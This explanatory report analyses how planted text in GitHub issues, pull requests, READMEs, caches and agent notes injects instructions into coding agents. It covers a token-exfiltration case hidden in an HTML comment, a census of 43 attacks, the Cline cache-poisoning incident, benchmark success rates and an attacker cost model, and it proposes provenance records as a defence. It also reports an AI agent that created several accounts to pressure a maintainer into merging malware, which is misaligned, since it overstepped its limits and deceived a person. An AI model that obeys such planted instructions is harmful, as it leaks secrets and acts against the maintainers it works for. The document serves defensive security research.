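# Provenance, trust labels and screening for the shared text that coding agents read

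## What coding agents read, and who can write it

A coding agent is a language model that reads and changes software projects, run by a program that gives it tools such as a file editor and a command line. Much of what it reads comes from shared sources, which are stores of text that several parties can write to. For example, anyone can usually file a bug report on a public project, and in some large projects an agent analyses each new report as soon as it appears. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a bug report that an agent will read.

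Defenders can run three kinds of check on the shared text that coding agents read. Provenance is the record of who wrote a text, in what role, when, in which version and by what route it arrived. A trust label is a machine-readable mark of how far an agent may trust the text. Screening means examining what the text says, or how someone has hidden it, before the agent reads it. The argument for these checks is that without them, an attacker can plant lasting malicious text with little effort. Whether that is right depends first on which texts reach an agent and who can write them.

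### GitHub's parts and permissions

Much of the evidence comes from GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where people store and develop software together. A *repository* holds a project's code and other files, along with each file's revision history. GitHub's *About repositories* defines a *branch* as a parallel version of the code in a repository. New work starts from the *default branch*, usually named "main", and finished work normally returns to it. A *fork* is a personal copy of someone else's repository, which the copy's owner can change without affecting the original. A *pull request* is a proposal to bring changes from one branch, often on a fork, into another, and to *merge* is to apply those changes. An *issue* is a bug report, suggestion, task or question about the project, with its own discussion thread. A *comment* is a post in such a thread or under a pull request. An *automated workflow*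 is a series of steps that GitHub runs when a certain event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. Many workflows have an *access token*, a string of characters that works in place of a password and gives its holder a set of permissions.

Maintainers, the people who run a project, have write access, so they can change files, merge pull requests and edit other people's comments. GitHub has five levels of access to an organization's repository, and the lowest, "read", is enough for outsiders to open issues, submit reviews and send pull requests from forks (GitHub, *Repository roles for organizations*). Everybody can read a public repository, so anyone with an account can open an issue there (GitHub glossary) if the project has issues switched on (GitHub, *Creating an issue*).

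Since 2026, maintainers have been able to limit who can write this text. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) dates the first controls, on pull requests, to February. On June 29, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced an optional setting that lets only people with write access open new issues. The setting doesn't restrict comments on existing issues, and a project that turns it on loses bug reports from most of its users.

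### The agent and its harness

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The *harness*, the program around the model, lets it act on a repository. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a harness that provides tools and manages the model's input. Anthropic's glossary lists accessing files, running commands, checking permissions and loading stored notes among a harness's functions. A harness can run on a developer's machine while the developer watches, or unattended in an automated workflow.

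*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study from the security company Radware, sorts the agents that work on GitHub projects by job. Triage agents label new issues and look for duplicates. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. Agents inside build-and-test workflows have access to a command line and often to the workflow's secrets. Others write the changes, either on their own after a maintainer assigns them an issue or alongside a developer in an editor. Agents of every kind commonly hold a GitHub access token.

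*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), explains how one harness works. The harness first assembles a prompt from a list of items, each with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). OpenAI's server converts the list into tokens, which are integers that represent pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens in reply. If the reply calls a tool, for example to read a file, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop continues until the model answers the user instead of calling another tool.

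Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which matters for security because text that the agent fetched at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth. It stays there until the conversation approaches the model's *context window*, the most tokens the model can handle at once, and the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version.

### One issue's path into a model

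On July 29, 2026, somebody opened issue #28575 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line. To a maintainer viewing the page, it looked like an ordinary bug report about a crash at startup when the user's key contained special characters. According to Nakibly and Babo, the issue's raw text also contained instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent, in a passage that GitHub never displays. The passage addressed the agent by name, described a fictitious maintenance mode, and directed it to copy the workflow's access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step could expose it.

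The two readers saw different documents because GitHub stores an issue as raw text in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, and generates the visible page from it. People read the page, while most agents receive the raw text.

Text in an issue can reach a model without anyone passing it on. Google's *Automation and triage processes* describes a workflow in the Gemini CLI repository that starts immediately after anyone opens or reopens an issue. A Gemini model analyses the title and body and chooses labels for subject area, type and priority. Another workflow runs every hour and applies the same analysis to issues that have no labels or still await triage. An issue can therefore reach a model more than once, and its author may have changed it in between. The hidden passage in #28575 was aimed at a different agent in the same project, the one that looks for duplicates. Google also offers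 this arrangement to other projects. Its *Meet your new AI coding teammate* describes an agent that responds to new issues and pull requests in the background and takes on further tasks when someone mentions it in a thread.

The harness still has to put the issue into the prompt. A template in the repository of Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, shows a common way to do this. The template opens with standing rules for the agent, including a ban on certain forms of command. Further down, it has slots into which the workflow copies the issue's title and description. The model receives the project's rules and the stranger's words as one continuous text.

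### Indirect prompt injection

*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that an agent reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. According to Nakibly and Babo, the attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens and can't reliably tell them apart. Older software can keep the two separate. A well-built database, for example, stores a customer's name as a value and never runs it as a command. Instructions and data are harder to separate in an issue, even in principle. A report that a menu should open on the left is both information about the software and a request to change it, and an agent that ignored every such request would be useless.

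The roles that Bolin describes help somewhat, because they indicate how much weight the model should give each item. But they are marks within the prompt, and whether the model follows them depends on its training. They help less where a template puts a stranger's text in the same item as the project's own rules.

A model can receive an injected instruction without following it. Nakibly and Babo replayed issue #28575 offline against five recent models, with simulated tools, and none carried out the instruction. Each model got a single response, and the replay only approximated the project's real workflow, so it doesn't show what Google's agent did with the issue in July.

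Researchers had demonstrated the route a year earlier. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* showed that if a maintainer assigned an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, hidden text in the issue could lead the agent to add a backdoor to its pull request. HTML comments were already removed from issues before Copilot received them, so the security company hid its text in other markup. It ran the attack on its own demonstration project.

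Sometimes an agent receives an issue's text without the user asking it to read the issue. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that when a developer opened one of GitHub's online development environments from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. Orca Security found the flaw, and Microsoft has since patched it.

### Hidden text

*Hidden text* is text in the raw source that the rendered page does not show to people but that an agent receives. The passage in #28575 was an HTML comment, a stretch of markup that browsers and GitHub's pages leave out, and Nakibly and Babo found nearly all the hidden text aimed at agents in that form. They describe several others:

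- Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape, and a writer can spell out a whole message in them.
- Mathematical notation can carry words in the same colour as the page background.
- Style rules can shrink an element to nothing or switch off its display. GitHub strips such rules from its own pages, but package registries and editor previews that show the same file may apply them.

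Text inside a code block does not count, since GitHub displays it as written.

Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack. Many projects put guidance for contributors in HTML comments inside their issue and pull-request templates, and GitHub copies the template into each new post, so an innocent author's report may contain hidden text that the author never wrote. An attacker also doesn't always need to hide an instruction, because a visible one reaches the model just as well. Hiding it matters only where a person might read the text before the model does.

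### Who can write each source

An issue is only one kind of text that a harness may give a model. The table lists the main kinds for a public repository with GitHub's optional restrictions switched off.

| Source | Who can write it | Who can change it later | Whose agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue title and body | Anyone with an account | The author; people with write access | The maintainers' triage agents; any agent assigned to the issue |
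| Comment | Anyone with an account | The author; people with write access | The maintainers' agents; contributors' agents that read the thread |
| Pull-request title and description | Anyone who can fork the repository | The author; people with write access | The maintainers' review and workflow agents |
| Files on an unmerged branch | The owner of the fork, or people with write access if the branch is in the project itself | The same people, with each new upload | The maintainers' review and workflow agents; agents of anyone who tries out the branch |
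| Files on the default branch | People with write access; outsiders once a maintainer merges their changes | People with write access; outsiders through later merges | The maintainers' agents; agents of everyone who works from a copy |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Whoever can write to the branch that holds them | The same people | Agents started in a copy of that branch |
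| A dependency's README (the introductory page of outside code that a project uses) | The dependency's maintainers | The same people, at any time | Agents of developers who use or consider using that code |
| Caches and agent notes | Earlier runs of an agent or workflow; the user | Later runs; anyone with access to the store | Later runs of the same agent, and other agents that share the store |

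The rows differ in whether the writer or the reader has authority over the project. Nakibly and Babo point out that maintainers write a README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Anyone can write an issue or pull request, and the maintainers' own agent reads it. Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy, because an outsider can get it to use permissions that the outsider lacks.

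Instruction files are ordinary repository files, but the harness loads them at the start of a session as standing instructions, which gives them an authority that a README lacks. Outsiders can't edit an agent's notes directly, but their text can still get in because the agent writes the notes as it works. If it copies a claim from a stranger's issue, the stranger's words reappear in later sessions without the issue they came from. Claude Code, for instance, keeps its notes on the user's machine, and Anthropic states that the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index into every new session.

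Nearly everything in the table is also *mutable*, meaning that somebody can change it after its author posts it, an agent reads it or a maintainer approves it. According to GitHub's *Editing an issue*, an issue's author can rewrite its description at any time, and the edit history stays available unless the author or someone with write access removes it. Under GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments*, anyone with write access can edit or delete a comment but can only edit the opening text of an issue or pull request. A maintainer who wants to remove a malicious passage from that text and keep the thread therefore has to edit the stranger's post. Two agents that follow the same link to an issue a day apart may read different text.

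### Poisoning the source and poisoning the model

*Persistent poisoning* means planting text in a shared source so that it can influence many later agent runs. Tricking a developer into pasting a bad instruction, by contrast, affects only that session. Whoever wrote issue #28575 targeted a single agent, but the issue stayed in the tracker, and Nakibly and Babo found the hidden passage intact on November 10, more than three months later. Any agent that fetched the raw text in that time would have received the passage.

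Researchers also use the word "poisoning" for an attack on training data, in which someone plants material in the texts used to train a model. Training on that material changes the model's weights, so the effect follows the model into every project that uses it, including projects that never read the planted text. Deleting the source page does not fix a model that has already trained on it, and the developer has to retrain or otherwise alter the model. Persistent poisoning of a shared source leaves the model unchanged and exposes only runs that read the text or something derived from it. A maintainer can end that exposure by removing the passage and any copies in notes, caches and forks.

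## Why planted text lasts and costs an attacker little

The hidden passage in issue #28575 stayed readable for more than three months, although anyone with write access to the project could have removed it. The argument for checking shared text is that this is normal, and that attackers can exploit it cheaply. It has five premises:

1. Anyone may post text to a public project.
2. Agents read that text without anyone asking them to.
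3. The text stays in place after people have stopped looking at it.
4. A failed attempt costs the attacker nothing.
5. One success can pay for many failures.

If all five hold, an attacker can post the same instruction in many places and benefit even if nearly every agent ignores it. The evidence supports most of this, but it is weakest on whether agents actually read the planted text, because Nakibly and Babo measured how long such text stays online but not how often agents fetch it.

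### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo came across issue #28575 while collecting every public issue and pull request opened on GitHub between June 1 and September 30, 2026, about 95 million items. To cover comments and earlier months, they added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub events, for a total of 142.7 million. GH Archive now captures only a small part of GitHub's activity. In August 2026 it held about 2% of the issue volume that the researchers had collected themselves, so their counts for comments and for the months before June are too low.

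A program searched the raw text for HTML comments and ignored the markers that known bots leave. About 4.9 million items, or 3.4%, still had hidden text. A fast language model picked out those that seemed to address an AI agent, a stronger model checked its choices, and a further step discarded text that GitHub had copied from projects' own templates. People then reviewed all 5,251 remaining items and judged that 2,281 addressed an agent and that 43 of these were attacks. Most of the other items that addressed an agent were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

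Nakibly and Babo counted a text as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, no matter who wrote it. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents, and outsiders' tests that were openly labelled as tests and could do no harm. Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. Nineteen were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens, sixteen to get the agent to do some job for the attacker, and eight to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that the issue had already passed review.

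Forty-three is a small sample for percentages, and the attacks aren't all separate events. One account filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue required any agent taking on the task to first follow the account and bookmark all its projects.

### Who posts, and whether an agent reads it

Posting is about as open as the argument requires. Thirty of the 43 attacks came from someone other than the repository's owner. Of those 30, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and the account behind the other no longer exists.

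The accounts were surprisingly old, given that a new one is free. Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, and only two were less than a month old. Some accounts probably belong to security researchers, since six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a test worked.

On September 1, 2026, somebody posted shell commands, hidden in HTML comments, to 61 public repositories, including those of the package manager Homebrew and the security scanner Trivy. The campaign targeted workflow scripts, not models, and a command ran only if a workflow pasted the post's text straight into a script. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026), which retells a report by The Register, says the 83 posts came from 74 accounts. Many of the accounts had genuine development histories,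 so Radware thinks the attacker had probably taken them over. An established account is harder to get than a new one, but it gets past a rule against new accounts. Blocking accounts less than a month old would have stopped two of the 35 attacks.

Whether an agent reads the text unasked depends on the project. In the census, 17 attacks addressed a project's triage agent, five an agent inside a build-and-test workflow, and two a review agent. Nine named tools or output fields that appear only in the project's workflow files, so those attackers had evidently checked that the project used an agent. The remaining 19 addressed any agent that might read the text. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still exist, 12 had fewer than ten stars (bookmarks by other users), and an agent may never have read the text in repositories like these.

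Enough projects use such agents to make it worthwhile for an attacker to search for them. Novee, a security company, showed in August 2026 that an attacker could use a public GitHub issue to take over agent workflows built on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

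### Text that stays where someone posted it

Planted text can last because it stays where the attacker posted it, a maintainer merges it into the project, or an agent or workflow copies it into something loaded by later runs.

Nakibly and Babo fetched the 43 attacks again on November 10, 2026, to see how many remained. The hidden text was intact in 34, one item had changed, and eight were gone. The attacker's own account had removed seven of those eight, all bait issues, along with their repositories. Microsoft's wassette had removed the other and was the only targeted project to remove an item. Excluding the eleven bait issues, 30 of the remaining 32 texts were still there. By the dates in the census, the surviving texts had been online for periods ranging from 48 days to more than eleven months, and more than half had been up for over four months.

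Maintainers had closed some of these issues, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text. That probably explains much of the persistence. People consider a closed issue finished, and the page never displays the planted passage, so nothing prompts anyone to delete it. The true survival rate may be somewhat lower than these figures, because the 43 wouldn't include attacks that maintainers deleted before the researchers collected them.

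A bigger problem is that agents may never read a text available to them. A triage agent usually reads an issue when somebody opens it and may not return once the issue has its labels. After that, the text reaches only agents that search the tracker, follow a link or compare a new report with old ones. In a busy tracker, agents could almost never read a closed issue. The census therefore shows that planted text lasts, but not that it keeps influencing agents.

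### Text that a project merges

Getting text merged is harder for an attacker, who must either get someone with write access to accept the change or steal that person's account. But merged text reaches far more agents, because it becomes part of the default branch and everyone who works from a copy of the project receives it.

Planted text also spreads when people copy the project. Besides the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, Nakibly and Babo found attacks in the READMEs of four repositories. These READMEs contained only two distinct texts, each found in one repository and a renamed copy of it. In one case the project's lead developer had added the text, an instruction for any language model reading it to buy a digital token.

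Hostile files can also sit in a repository without its owners acting on them. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that began on November 10, in which an attacker with 4,837 stolen accounts opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. In more than 100 repositories, the attacker inserted a credential-stealing script into malicious workflow files from a different campaign in October, which the owners had evidently not removed. The November attacker used scripts rather than instructions to a model. The attacker also didn't need the script to last, and withdrew it within a minute of pushing it. About two days into the campaign, 92% of the test pull requests were still open.

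### Text that later runs load

When an agent or workflow copies an attacker's material into a file, a cache or its own notes, it is harder to notice that the material is still there. Deleting the original post no longer ends the exposure, and a later run may have no sign that an outsider contributed to what it loads.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a weakness of this kind. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that on December 21, 2025 the developers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude analysed each new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow's own permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change code.

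However, it shared a cache with the workflow that built Cline's nightly releases. A cache holds files that GitHub keeps between workflow runs so that each run needn't prepare them again. An attacker could use an instruction in an issue's title to get Claude to run commands, force the genuine files out of the cache, and put altered ones in their place. The next nightly run would load those files and execute the attacker's code, which would then have access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

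The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline's developers didn't act on the report until February 9, when Khan made it public, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. By then, anybody with a GitHub account could have exploited the flaw for 50 days, according to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). While replacing the exposed credentials, the developers deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On February 17, somebody used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that Cline's users hadn't asked for. The version stayed up for about eight hours. Rizwan reports that it contained no malicious code and that nobody took users' data.

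The post-mortem explains how an outsider could have obtained the token but doesn't trace the theft step by step. If the attacker used that route, the injected text needed to work only once. Its effects carried over into the cache and led to the theft of the token, which outlived the workflow that had exposed it. Planted text can therefore still do harm after it is removed, if its effects last.

Novee found a simpler case in OpenAI's own repository, where a workflow used Codex, the company's coding agent, to look for duplicate issues in two passes. SC Media reports that instructions could persist between the passes, so a malicious file from the first could steer the agent in the second. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* also lists this persistence, and adds that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed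 the flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* notes that Novee found its flaws in the vendors' own repositories with default settings, and that all three vendors have released mitigations. The instructions in the Codex case only had to last until the second pass, but the same mechanism would work over a longer period wherever agents keep notes.

Attackers can also use issues to get agents to make lasting changes to a project. Vaughan (2026) summarises results from IssueTrojanBench, a set of malicious issues used to test coding agents. Requests to alter an instruction file so that the agent would stop asking for approval succeeded 84.7% of the time, and requests to create hidden scripts that contact an attacker's server succeeded 59.8% of the time. Either change would put later runs at risk if it stayed in the working copy or a maintainer merged it.

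### What failure costs and what success is worth

Attackers behave as if failed attempts do them little harm. In the September campaign, 77 of the 83 posts went up in 43 minutes. Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases, and couldn't say whether the attacker had changed any code. Earlier in the year, another attacker, who also targeted scripts, sent out more than 500 malicious pull requests in six waves from at least six accounts. VPNCentral's *New GitHub Actions attack chain hides in fake CI updates*, citing findings by the security company Wiz, reports that this attacker compromised at least two npm packages.

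People who target agents also retry. In one project in the census, an attacker filed the same request twice and disguised the characters the second time to get past filters. According to a timeline of the Cline incident in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an account called "glthub-actions" (with an "l" in place of the first "i") opened and closed several test issues in Cline's tracker on January 31. The vulnerable workflow stayed in place for another nine days.

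A failed attempt still sets an attacker back a little, though less when nobody reads the agent's output. A well-informed attack takes some study of the target's workflow, and GitHub can suspend the account that posts it. A failure can also warn the target. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pointed out the injection in 24 of them. A maintainer who reads such a warning can change the workflow to defeat later attempts.

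What an attacker gains from a successful attack depends on the agent's permissions. In Cline's case, a successful attacker could publish software to everyone who had installed Cline, which could justify a great many failed attempts. An agent that can only read issues and add labels offers an attacker much less, so defenders can partly control whether an attack is worthwhile by limiting the agent's permissions.

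### A simple cost model

Two formulas connect these premises. The first gives the number of times agents read a planted text:

readings = reading rate × lifetime

If agents fetch an issue twice a week and it stays up for 15 weeks, about as long as #28575 had been up by November 10, they read it 30 times. If a maintainer deletes it after one week, they read it twice. How long it stays up makes no difference if no agent ever fetches it.

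The second gives the chance that at least one attempt works:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The attack success rate, *p*, is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim, and *n* is the number of independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.02 and there are 61 independent attempts, matching the number of repositories in the September campaign, the probability that all of them fail is 0.98^61, or about 29%. The probability of at least one success is therefore about 71%.

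The 2% is only an illustration, but the campaigns against scripts give a rough sense of scale. Two known cases in 61 repositories is about 3%, and two packages from 500 pull requests is 0.4%. Both rates could be too low, and neither measures how often a model would follow planted instructions.

If each attempt costs the attacker *c*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. The table uses an invented cost of one dollar per attempt.

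| *p* | Chance of at least one success in 61 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71% | 35 | $50 |
| 0.002 | 11% | 347 | $500 |
| 0.0002 | 1% | 3,466 | $5,000 |

If a model follows planted instructions a hundredth as often, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many attempts for each success. That may be enough to protect a hobby project, but probably not a project whose release credentials can be used to send code to millions of machines, unless the attacker runs out of targets before succeeding.

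### Why repeated readings are not independent

The 30 readings from the first formula should not be used directly as *n* in the second, because they are not independent. When one agent reads the same passage 30 times, the model, the harness and the text are the same each time. The model's output varies somewhat at random, but an agent that ignored the passage once will probably ignore it again. In the extreme case, 2% of agents always obey a particular text and the rest never do. Sixty-one readings by one agent then give the attacker a 2% chance of being obeyed at least once, whereas one reading by each of 61 unrelated agents gives a 71% chance.

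In the replay, Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 attacks to five models. The models complied in eight of the 215 runs on the raw text, and all eight involved the same model. That pattern would be extremely unlikely if every run had the same independent chance of success.

Separate projects aren't fully independent either, since many use the same few models and similar workflow templates. A text that fails against a popular model probably fails in most projects that use it, and one that works may work in many projects at once. Repeated readings gain some independence when something changes between them, such as the model's version, the task or the text, which its author can edit.

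Once an attacker's words are copied into notes that the harness loads at the start of every session, the reading rate in the first formula becomes the rate at which people start sessions, and the lifetime no longer depends on the original post. A few weeks in such a file could produce more readings than a year in a closed issue.

Each defence acts on a different term:

| Defence | Term it changes |
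|---|---|
| Limiting who may post | The number of attempts and the cost of each |
| Withholding outsiders' text from the agent | Reading rate |
| Removing planted text and its copies | Lifetime |
| Screening text, stripping HTML comments or using a more resistant model | *p* |
| Giving the agent fewer permissions and secrets | The value of a success |

Withholding text from an agent protects it even if it would have obeyed the text, and nobody has to recognise the attack first. But withholding requires knowing who wrote the text, so provenance matters even though it changes none of these terms by itself.

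### The objection that attacks are rare

The census found about one attack in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments, which is a good reason for most projects not to spend much on this problem yet. The number of attacks wasn't clearly rising either. New issues and pull requests contained 15 attacks in June (including the eleven bait issues), five in July, eight in August and four in September, while the monthly number of new items grew by more than half.

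Attack rates differ widely between projects, though. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Gemini CLI alone received four between March 7 and August 19. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and Gemini CLI's numbers rose by about 7,300 in that period, so roughly one in every 2,000 posts was an attack. This estimate is crude because the period starts and ends with an attack, but it is more than a thousand times the average rate.

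By design, the census also left out visible instructions, code, commit messages and instruction files, and counted only hidden text. An attacker could exploit Cline's workflow through an issue's visible title, so the 43 wouldn't include an attack of that kind.

None of this fully answers the objection. If planting text for agents were both easy and profitable, more people would probably do it. Perhaps attackers find scripts a better target, since a workflow that pastes text into a shell runs it every time, while a model may not follow it. If so, attacks on agents could become more common as projects fix their scripts, or once somebody finds a text that works reliably on a popular model. The census doesn't show such an increase so far.

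### The objection that strong models resist

Current models often ignore planted instructions. In the replay, Nakibly and Babo gave each of five models the attack's title and raw text, a short description of the targeted agent's job, and four simulated tools. They counted a response as compliance only if the model took the injected action and did not take it when given the same item without HTML comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight of the 43 attacks (19%), in one case only partly. Those eight were four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets.

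Seven of Luna's eight failures involved triage agents. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model, so the weakest result may be the most relevant to triage. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which stops the attack but also leaves the issue without labels.

A model that resisted all 43 attempts could still be vulnerable. If it obeyed 2% of such texts, it would have about a 42% chance of resisting 43 independent attempts. The four resistant models faced 172 attempts in total, and at the same rate the chance of resisting them all would be about 3%, so their rate on these particular texts is probably below 2%. But each model gave only one response per attack, and the attackers had probably not tested their texts on these models. An attacker who could revise a text after each failure might do better.

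Agents do much worse when the planted material is code that they run in the course of their work. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, introduce a benchmark called CIPR, short for Coding In Poisoned Repos. They put malicious code into 20 real repositories and asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to do ordinary tasks in them, for 1,920 runs in total. An attack succeeded if a secret file's contents reached a server that stood in for the attacker's. The success rate depended heavily on the task:

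| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatically generated attacks that poison files in a repository succeeded more than 60% of the time on average. The resulting 384 poisoned repositories also worked against commercial agents in trials with four harnesses and 12 models. Running the tests was the most dangerous task, including with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in another harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. An agent that runs the tests executes the poisoned file directly, while one that fixes a bug reads and changes code more selectively. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often but didn't clearly reduce the attacks' success rate, often because the warning came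 after the code had run.

These results are consistent with the replay because the attacks are different. The code in CIPR only has to escape notice, not persuade the model, and a developer who ran the same tests by hand could have lost the same secret. The attacker also needs more access. Zhu and colleagues assume someone who can change any file in the repository, through a malicious pull request or a stolen account, whereas most of the 43 attacks in the census needed only permission to open an issue. In the cost model, poisoned code has a high *p* and a high *c*, while a stranger's issue has a low *p* and a very low *c*. An attacker can move from planting text in an issue to poisoning code if an agent that reads the issue also has permission to change the code.

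## Provenance: what must be known about a text's origin

A project can keep strangers' text away from its agent only if it can tell which text came from strangers. GitHub shows a name and a date above every issue and comment, which is usually enough for a person skimming the page. A harness needs more information, because the named account may have copied the text from elsewhere, had a different role when it posted the text, or edited it recently.

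The idea of recording provenance is older than coding agents. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes where a piece of data came from in terms of the things, activities and people behind it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, adapts PROV to agents.

### What a known origin does not prove

A text is authentic if the person it names wrote it. It has integrity, in the cryptographic sense, if nobody has altered it since a stated time. (GitHub uses "integrity levels" differently, to mean a kind of trust label.) It is harmless if an agent can read it without doing damage. A digital signature can establish authenticity and integrity, within limits, but neither a signature nor a complete provenance record can show that a text is harmless.

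The README that told language models to buy a digital token came from the project's lead developer. A perfect provenance record would have shown this, but an agent that obeyed the README would still have wasted its user's money. Conversely, most bug reports from unknown accounts are harmless.

Provenance is useful because a program can check it with a fixed rule. For example, a program can check whether an account belonged to a project on a certain day, and an attacker can't change that fact by wording the text differently. To judge whether a text is harmful, a person or another model has to interpret it, and an attacker can try to fool either one.

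### A minimal record

Six fields are enough for most decisions about shared text. Each is there because leaving it out allows a particular mistake.

The first thing to record about a text is the account that posted it, since most rules start from the account. However, one person or agent can control several accounts. WorkOS describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent a pull request containing malware to an unsuspecting open-source maintainer. The model had registered several GitHub accounts and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer closed the pull request. According to Hyrax's *The AISI Mythos 5 Incident* (2026), agents went outside their authorised scope in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs, and this was the most serious case. An account field would therefore support a rule about what a particular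 account may do, but not a rule that counts how many people agree.

The role must be the one the account held when it posted the text. Otherwise, an instruction that a stranger posted in March would look like an insider's once that person joined the project in June. Role information can also disappear. When Nakibly and Babo looked up the accounts that posted their 43 attacks in November 2026, GitHub reported an owner, member or collaborator for only six, although repository owners' accounts had posted 13. The other seven of those 13 were bait issues whose repositories no longer existed.

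The time shows whether a text existed before or after an event such as a maintainer's approval of the task. The version identifies the exact words the agent received. A harness can record the version as a *hash*, a short fingerprint that is computed from the text and changes if any character changes. It should compute the hash from the raw text, since a hash of the visible page would stay the same if someone altered only a hidden passage.

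The route is how the text travelled from its author to the prompt. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows why an address alone doesn't establish where a text came from. It examines a *commit* (a saved set of changes) that has a page under GitHub's own actions/checkout repository, although the project never merged it. GitHub shares storage between a repository and its forks, so a commit from any fork can also be reached through the original repository's address. An agent that followed such a link could mistake a stranger's code for GitHub's.

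The last field lists any earlier texts that the text derives from, such as a template, a quotation or a document that an agent summarised. Without this field, copied words are attributed to whoever copied them.

Suppose that a maintainer answers an issue by pasting in a workaround from a chat with a user, and an agent reads the thread the next day. The record for this invented comment might look like this:

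| Field | Entry | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | "lena-k" | GitHub |
| Role when written | Member of the organization that owns the repository | GitHub, if the harness saved the role at the time |
| Time | Posted November 3, 2026, 14:05; edited 16:40 | GitHub |
| Version | Hash of the raw text after the edit | The harness computes it |
| Route | Comment on issue #412, fetched directly from GitHub on November 4 | The harness's own log |
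| Derived from | First paragraph: nothing. Second paragraph: a chat message from a user without a role in the project | The maintainer, who has to volunteer it |

The entries aren't equally reliable. Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of record: those that software emits as it runs, those that a person or model infers afterwards, and those that an agent declares about itself. They consider the last kind the weakest. By that standard, the first five entries are fairly strong and the last entry is weak. They also ask whether anything protects a record against later changes. They found no such protection reported in any of the descriptions of agent-monitoring systems they reviewed, so a reader has to trust whoever keeps the log.

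### Author association and its gaps

GitHub supplies the role through *author association*, which describes an account's relation to a project. The values are listed under *GHCommentAuthorAssociation* in the documentation for a Java library by Kawaguchi. An *owner* owns the repository, a *member* belongs to the organization that owns it, and a *collaborator* has accepted an invitation to work on it. A *contributor* has previously committed to the repository. Newcomers get one of two values, depending on whether they have committed anywhere on GitHub before. Everyone else is labeled *none*.

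The value "Contributor" causes most of the problems because it records a past contribution and doesn't imply any current permission. Someone whose only contribution was correcting a typo in 2019 still qualifies. Developers have misread it. One Apache bot's code counted contributors as committers, Apache's word for people with write access, until Ovilia (2020) removed "Contributor" from the check in *fix*.

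A project can also reject genuine text if it treats every contributor as an outsider. GitHub lets people keep their membership of an organization private, and it then labels them as contributors. Nakibly and Babo therefore checked the contributors in their data against each repository's commit history to find the people who ran the project. Of the 1,519 hidden notes that projects had left for their own agents, 299 came from project leads whom GitHub labelled as contributors. A rule that accepted only owners, members and collaborators would have rejected these notes, about a fifth of the total.

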